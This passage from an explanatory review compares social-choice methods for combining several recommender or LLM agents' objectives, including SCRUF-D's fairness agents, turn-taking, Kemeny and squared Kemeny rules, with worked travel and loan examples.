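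Briman and colleagues also give a formula that minimises the weighted sum of distances. It is harsher on the lone agent because, like the median in the earlier example of three agents on a line, it puts the compromise exactly on the larger coalition's text whenever the sizes differ. They are mistaken in saying that it amounts to the weighted average in ordinary space.

A small example in the paper shows how a majority can leave an agent out. Agents B and C are 2 units apart, and agent A is 3 units from B and 5 from C. The mediator proposes a text halfway between B and C, both accept it, and the process stops with two of the three agents in agreement. The distances imply that this text is 4 units from A.

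| Text | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | Sum | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise between B and C | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| B's original text | 3 | 0 | 2 | **5** | **3** |
| Status quo | 9 | 6 | 8 | 23 | 9 |

B's original text has a smaller total distance and a smaller largest distance than the compromise, so both the additive rule and least misery would select it. The mediator was looking for a text for two agents, not three, so it missed B's.

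With the settings in the example, the mediator picks one agent at random and pairs it with its nearest neighbour, so chance determines who is left out. If the mediator picks B or C, it leaves out A. If it picks A, it pairs A with B and leaves out C. B is always in the majority because it is in the middle.

In the main simulations, between 10 and 1,000 agents sought a shared sentence of at most 15 words about tackling global warming. Briman and colleagues compared five mediators by the average number of suggestions needed to form a majority:

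| Mediator | Average number of suggestions |
|---|---|
| Best of ten drafts, three different prompts | 4.8, 5.1 and 5.5 |
| A single draft | 7.5 |
| A random sentence | 41.8 |

Drafting several options and choosing one by calculation was faster than using the model's first draft, which fits the finding about the Habermas Machine's simulated election. But even random sentences eventually won a majority, so a majority can't have been a very demanding target. The other measure of success was the average distance between the final text and the ideals of the agents in the winning coalition. It leaves out agents outside the coalition, so the text could move further from all of them without affecting the result.

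The geometry also depends on agents finding sentences with similar meanings similarly acceptable, which Briman and colleagues acknowledge may not hold in every domain. "Ban short flights" and "do not ban short flights" are similar sentences, but an agent that wants one is unlikely to accept the other as a close alternative. *LLM Agent Collaboration for Educational Strategy Design* (2025) uses a related method with agents in assigned education roles. A moderator computes a "consensus embedding" from their recommendations and turns it back into words, but a point between two recommendations may be useless to both agents.

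Briman and colleagues allow a stricter stopping rule, up to full consensus, but their simulations use a simple majority. In the small example, requiring consensus would not have improved the text. A would have accepted the compromise between B and C if asked, because it is 4 units from A and the status quo is 9 units away. If the status quo is bad enough, every agent will approve almost any text, including one that gives an agent far less than it could have had.

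## Rules that reserve influence for a lone objective

Suppose the system in the four-city example must recommend three cities instead of one. The additive rule lists Paris, Porto and Brno. Under turn-taking, each agent adds its favourite of the remaining cities. The popularity agent adds Paris, the personalisation agent adds Porto because Paris is already on the list, and the sustainability agent adds Sibiu.

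| Agent | Additive list (Paris, Porto, Brno) | Turn-taking list (Paris, Porto, Sibiu) | Best possible list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 22 | 18 | 22 |
| Personalisation | 21 | 18 | 21 |
| Sustainability | 11 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | **54** | **51** | |

Turn-taking lowers the total score by 3 points compared with the additive list but gives the sustainability agent 4 more. The additive list is the best possible one for the other two agents and leaves the sustainability agent 9 points short of its best. With turn-taking, the sustainability agent falls 5 points short, and the other two fall 4 and 3 points short.

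An agent has proportional influence when its share of the output matches its share of the weight. Here each agent has a third of the weight and fills a third of the list. Turn-taking achieves this only if the list has room for everyone. With two places, the agent that goes last gets nothing, unless the order rotates between requests.

Researchers have studied proportional influence closely in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (Thach, Sha and Chan, 2026) uses a definition based on what a group could afford with its share of the budget. For a lone agent whose share is a third of a three-city list, the definition requires a list worth at least as much to that agent as its favourite city alone, which is 10 points for the sustainability agent. The additive list passes, because its cities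 are worth 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 points to that agent. A guarantee like this only sets a minimum, which several mediocre options can meet as well as one good option can.

According to Thach and colleagues, proportional rules may also severely reduce total satisfaction, and one of the best known, the Method of Equal Shares, typically leaves part of the budget unspent. The researchers had language models write and refine new budgeting rules, then tested the rules on more than 600 real votes. The new rules generally produced more total satisfaction than existing proportional rules and were about as fair.

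### Fairness agents in a loan recommender

A system that makes many recommendations can also make up for a poor result later. Aird, Farastu and colleagues (2023) built a recommender that does this, SCRUF-D, described in *Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice*. Their main example is Kiva, a non-profit website where people lend small sums to borrowers, mostly in the developing world.

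SCRUF-D's agents represent fairness concerns in a formal decision procedure, as *Robin Burke on Social Choice for Fair Recommendations* (2026) points out; they are not language models. Each agent consists of three functions. The first measures, from 0 to 1, how fair recent recommendations have been to the agent's concern. The second estimates, on the same scale, how receptive the current user is, and the third scores the items. An ordinary recommender represents the user and always takes part.

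When a user arrives, the system first decides which fairness agents will take part. One method is a lottery in which agent i's chance of selection is proportional to

(1 − mᵢ) × cᵢ

where mᵢ is its recent fairness score and cᵢ is the user's compatibility with its concern. An agent whose concern has done badly therefore gains influence, and one that has met its target has none until its score falls again. Collab-REC's formula works the other way, since an agent whose cities miss their filters loses weight.

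Aird and colleagues illustrate the process with six loans, of which the system recommends three. The recommender has 75 percent of the weight and the selected fairness agent has 25 percent. For the first user, the lottery selects an agent that promotes health loans. That user's list has no African loans, so the Africa agent's fairness score falls to 0.25. The gender agent's score is 0.9, and the other two agents' fairness goals are met. In the example, the lottery selects the Africa agent for the next user. If that user were equally compatible with both concerns, the agent's chance of selection would be 88 percent (its shortfall of 0.75 out of a total of 0.85).

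| Loan | Recommender's rating | Score for user 1 (health agent) | Score for user 2 (Africa agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, Middle East (first) | 0.60 | **0.450** | **0.450** |
| Clothing, Central America | 0.50 | **0.375** | **0.375** |
| Health, Central America | 0.30 | **0.475** | 0.225 |
| Clothing, Middle East (second) | 0.30 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Agriculture, Africa | 0.00 | 0.000 | **0.250** |
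| Health, Africa | 0.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The recommended loans are in bold. For the second user, the choice between the two African loans is random. By the time a third user arrives, all four agents are satisfied, and that user gets the recommender's list unchanged.

The second user's list includes a loan that the recommender rated at zero for that person. This is possible because of the 25 percent weight, which somebody has to choose. The lottery also compares one agent's fairness score with another's. Aird and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the scores are comparable, but they consider it a weaker assumption than that fairness is comparable with, say, revenue.

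### What the allocation and voting rules achieved

Aird and colleagues compared three ways of allocating influence. "Least fair" selects the agent with the lowest fairness score, regardless of the user. The lottery uses the formula above to select one agent, and "weighted" allocation includes every agent and weights them by the same formula.

They combined each of these with four voting rules. Rescoring adds a bonus to the items an agent wants to promote, and Borda adds up the points each item gets for its rank. Copeland counts how many other items each item beats in head-to-head votes. Ranked Pairs accepts head-to-head results in order from most to least decisive, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted.

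The experiments used a dataset of 110,371 lending actions by 4,005 Kiva users and the MovieLens dataset, which has about a million ratings of 3,900 films by 6,040 people. Each experiment had two fairness agents. For MovieLens, one agent's target was 28 percent non-English films among the recommendations, and the other's was 12 percent films with female writers or directors.

The table shows how close each film category came to its target, where 1 means it met the target exactly. Accuracy is nDCG, a standard score that gives more credit for placing relevant items near the top. For SCRUF-D, Aird and colleagues chose the fairest setting that lost no more than 5 percent of the recommender's accuracy. OFair and Multi-FR are earlier methods.

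| Method | Accuracy | Non-English films | Films by women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender alone | **0.0331** | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Lottery, rescoring | 0.0327 | 1.10 | 0.31 |
| Least fair, rescoring | 0.0321 | 1.15 | 0.32 |
| Weighted, rescoring | 0.0318 | 1.24 | 0.35 |
| Weighted, Borda | 0.0318 | 1.05 | 0.36 |
| Weighted, Copeland | 0.0315 | 1.01 | 0.39 |
| Weighted, Ranked Pairs | 0.0316 | 1.19 | 0.39 |
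| Least fair, Ranked Pairs | 0.0314 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| OFair | 0.0261 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Multi-FR | 0.0076 | 1.08 | 1.72 |

The lottery with rescoring nearly tripled the exposure of films by women and reduced accuracy by about 1 percent. But in every version of SCRUF-D, films by women stayed at or below 40 percent of their target, while non-English films exceeded theirs. Under least-fair allocation, the agent for films by women should have had most of the turns, yet the share of non-English films more than doubled, possibly because the two categories overlap.

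Aird and colleagues summarise the two scores, m₁ and m₂, with a formula that favours even results:

combined fairness = ¼ × (√m₁ + √m₂)²

Weighted rescoring scores 0.73 on this measure and weighted Copeland scores 0.66, but the measure also counts exposure beyond the target, for which the agents get no credit. With scores capped at 1, weighted rescoring falls to 0.64 and weighted Copeland stays at 0.66. Weighted Copeland does more for the objective that is further behind.

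On the Kiva data, the two agents promoted large loans and loans from the 16 countries with the lowest funding rates. The recommender alone scored 0.66 for fairness on one concern and 0.04 on the other. Every version of SCRUF-D except weighted Borda (0.65 and 0.51) raised both scores to about 1, and accuracy rose from 0.0074 to between 0.0080 and 0.0090. Multi-FR was less fair (0.45 and 0.62) but about three times as accurate, at 0.0262. Multi-FR generates its own recommendations, whereas SCRUF-D reorders another system's. Aird and colleagues suspect that their underlying recommender offered too narrow a range of loans.

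The best combination therefore depended on the data. In an earlier study, *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF*, Aird, All and colleagues (2023) found that different classes of rule produced different but consistent trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. In these experiments, both agents also defined fairness the same way, as a target share of recommendations. Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024) later combined agents with different definitions.

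### Making up for a poor result later

To see how well SCRUF-D balances two concerns over time, Aird and colleagues simulated 1,500 users. The first 500 were receptive to the second agent's concern, the next 500 to the first agent's, and the last 500 to neither in particular. The measure was cumulative fairness regret, which adds up an agent's distance from a perfect score after each user:

Gᵢ = Σ (1 − mᵢ)

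Aird and colleagues report that SCRUF-D's allocation methods reduced regret at least tenfold. The journal version, *Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice* (2024), adds overall fairness scores that are hard to reconcile with this. The second agent's average score was 0.13 without SCRUF-D and only 0.19 with it. If regret uses the same scale, that agent's regret with SCRUF-D was at least 0.81 per user, and it could not have fallen tenfold because regret cannot exceed 1 per user. Both results could be right if they use different targets, or if the tenfold improvement applies only to the first agent.

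Later compensation suits some objectives better than others. Crowding in Paris depends on how many travellers go there in total, so a sustainability agent that loses on one request can recover on the next. A traveller who wanted a cheap trip gains nothing when somebody else gets one. Aird and colleagues give the stronger example of a recommender that sometimes reinforces racist stereotypes. Better lists at other times would not make that acceptable, so the agent responsible for preventing it would have to take part every time.

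Relying only on past results can also waste rare opportunities. If few users are receptive to a concern, its agent should probably take part whenever such a user arrives, even if the agent's recent score is good. Aird and colleagues suggest that the allocation step could account for expected future users.

### Kemeny and squared Kemeny

Copeland and Ranked Pairs were hard to tune when only one fairness agent took part. If the recommender had more weight than the agent, it won every head-to-head comparison, and if it had less, it lost them all. Kemeny's rule treats a minority the same way, but a small change to its formula makes the rule proportional.

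Kemeny's rule and Squared Kemeny both use the swap distance between two rankings, the number of pairs of options that they put in opposite orders. If ranking i has weight wᵢ and is at distance dᵢ from the output, Kemeny's rule chooses the output with the smallest Σ wᵢdᵢ, while Squared Kemeny minimises Σ wᵢdᵢ². The mathematician John Kemeny proposed both in 1959, but later researchers largely ignored the second until Lederer, Peters and Wąs argued for it in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024).

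In the four-city example, the popularity and personalisation agents both rank the cities Paris, Porto, Brno, Sibiu. The sustainability agent ranks them in reverse, so it disagrees with the other two on all six pairs. The majority has two thirds of the weight.

| Output's distance from the majority | Distance from the sustainability agent | Kemeny's total | Squared Kemeny's total |
|---|---|---|---|
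| 0 | 6 | **2.00** | 12 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.33 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.67 | **8** |
| 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 9 |
| 6 | 0 | 4.00 | 24 |

Kemeny's rule returns the majority's ranking unchanged. Squared Kemeny moves two swaps away from it, so the sustainability agent, with a third of the weight, gets its preferred order on a third of the pairs. More generally, if two camps disagree on D pairs and one has weight w, the squared total is lowest when the output is (1 − w) × D swaps from that camp's ranking, rounded to a whole number.

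Lederer and colleagues give the example of six hotels in New Haven. Ranking them by price and by guest score puts 10 pairs of hotels in opposite orders. With 70 percent of the weight on price, squared Kemeny follows the price ranking on 7 of those pairs and the score ranking on 3, while Kemeny's rule would follow the price ranking on all 10.

A lone objective can lose under Kemeny's rule even when no criterion has a majority. Lederer and colleagues ranked 25 cities by income (40 percent of the weight), air quality (30 percent) and sunshine (30 percent). Kemeny's rule put the five richest cities at the top, in order of income. Two of them, Zurich and Dublin, are among the five least sunny. Squared Kemeny replaced those two with Toronto and Dubai. Dubai is the sunniest of the 25 but has some of the worst air, so the new top five still includes a city that ranks very low on one criterion.

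### What each rule costs

Kemeny's rule can leave a minority with nothing, but it produces the ranking with the smallest average distance from the agents' rankings. In the four-city example, that average is 2 swaps, compared with 2.67 for squared Kemeny. Kemeny's rule is also a good choice when the agents' rankings are noisy estimates of one correct order, because the majority is then more likely to be right. This reason applies better to factual questions than to conflicting objectives.

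Squared Kemeny has a higher average distance and is easier to manipulate. Like the mean in the earlier example of agents on a line, it lets an agent gain by exaggerating. Computing either rule exactly is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the number of options grows. Lederer and colleagues still computed squared Kemeny reasonably quickly for up to 80 options. Three Collab-REC agents propose at most 30 different cities in total, but each agent would have to rank all of them, not only its own ten.

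Squared Kemeny's proportionality is also less exact outside simple cases such as two opposed camps. With six options and a complicated mix of rankings, it can return the exact reverse of a ranking that has about 17 percent of the weight. Lederer and colleagues proved a bound which implies that, for long lists, the result agrees with an agent that has a third of the weight on at least about 13 percent of pairs, however the others vote.

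Even exact proportionality over pairs of cities does not guarantee a lone objective's favourite a place near the top. Five rankings of the four cities tie under squared Kemeny, since each is two swaps from the majority's ranking. One is Paris, Sibiu, Porto, Brno, which starts with the same three cities as the turn-taking list, in a different order. Another is Porto, Brno, Paris, Sibiu, which starts with the three cities on the additive list. If travellers see only three cities, the tie-break decides whether they see Sibiu. A designer who wants to reserve places should use a rule that allocates places, such as turn-taking or Collab-REC's rank-discounted score in its opening round.

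### The Fair Agents proposal

Forster and colleagues propose applying rules like these to LLM agents. Their framework, Fair Agents, has at least one agent for each of three kinds of stakeholder: users, providers such as hotels, and third parties such as local residents. Each agent submits a ranked list, with written reasons if it has any, and a voting rule combines the lists. An agent's policies stay hidden from the others to discourage strategic voting. Some agents could be ordinary recommenders or simple filters.

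One of the two ideas the framework borrows from SCRUF-D is fairness regret, which Forster and colleagues apply to a single output. Summing regret over many requests can hide complete losses, as Collab-REC's averages can, so a designer should report the worst results alongside the total.

Another approach is to call on an agent only when its objective is relevant to the request or has recently been poorly met. This saves computation, but the system may skip an agent whose objective has been met well lately. That would be a mistake when the objective is specific to an individual traveller, because good results for earlier travellers don't help the current one.

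Forster and colleagues list Borda, Copeland, Ranked Pairs and variants of Kemeny as candidate rules. The choice of rule matters a great deal for a lone agent. In the four-city example, however, Borda, Copeland, Ranked Pairs and ordinary Kemeny all rank Paris first, Porto second and Brno third, so a designer who compared only these four could wrongly conclude that the rule makes no difference.

Fair Agents presents a framework but no experiments yet. Forster and colleagues plan to compare voting rules with mediation by a language model, and to include a version without LLMs. Comparing against that version would show whether LLM agents add anything to what ordinary recommenders and a voting rule can provide.

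### Adding a second popularity agent

Proportional rules divide influence among agents, but a designer decides how many agents there are. Suppose someone adds a second popularity agent with the same ratings as the first. The sustainability agent's share of the weight falls from a third to a quarter, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Under turn-taking with three places, it gets nothing if it goes last, because the second popularity agent takes Brno. Under squared Kemeny, its share of the six pairs falls from 2 to 1.5, which the rule rounds to 1 or 2.

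The usual remedy is to give weights to objectives instead of agents. If popularity has a third of the weight no matter how many agents promote it, adding an exact copy of one of those agents doesn't change the result. Lederer and colleagues' formula works this way, since a user can set the weight of each criterion directly. In SCRUF-D, two copies of an agent would double its concern's weight in the lottery, but only until the concern met its target, when the weight of both copies would drop to zero.

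However, someone still has to decide what counts as one objective. Forster and colleagues suggest dividing sustainability into social, economic and environmental parts, each with its own agent. The division is reasonable because these are different concerns, but it would triple sustainability's influence if every agent had equal weight. Conversely, the popularity and sustainability agents in Collab-REC have different names but often look for the same quiet cities. Comparing the agents' lists over many requests would reveal such overlaps.

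### Protecting a goal the user never had

Protecting every agent's objective equally can put the designer's goals into the user's answer. A traveller who asks for famous cities and gets Sibiu, for example, might object that they never asked for sustainability. Equal protection can also extend to bad goals. Aird and colleagues acknowledge that SCRUF-D has no built-in idea of fairness, so an agent could use it to promote harmful or unfair results. An agent that seeks to increase a booking platform's commissions would get the same reserved place as one that represents local residents.

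One reply is that recommendations affect people who never use the system. Residents of a crowded city have an interest in where travellers go, and Kiva's mission includes financial inclusion for borrowers whom lenders may overlook. This justifies giving some objectives influence, but not giving all of them the same amount. Aird and colleagues use four possible reasons from the economist Hervé Moulin: a group may have a right from outside the system, such as a legal one; it may deserve compensation for a disadvantage; it may have earned a reward for good performance; or it may be able to make the best use of the resource. A designer who can give none of these reasons for an objective has little basis for reserving influence for it. The researchers looked for such reasons at Kiva by interviewing its stakeholders.

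A second reply, used in SCRUF-D, is to put the user first and promote other goals mainly to people who are receptive to them. The recommender always takes part, and a designer can limit the loss of accuracy, as the 5 percent limit did in the film experiment. The drawback is that the most flexible users bear most of that loss. Aird and colleagues call users "bossy" when their narrow interests leave no room for the system's fairness goals. Those users get fully personalised lists, while more tolerant users get the loans or films that the fairness agents promote. Requiring every user to accept some promoted items would spread the loss more evenly, but it would also put Sibiu back on the list of a traveller who wanted only famous cities.
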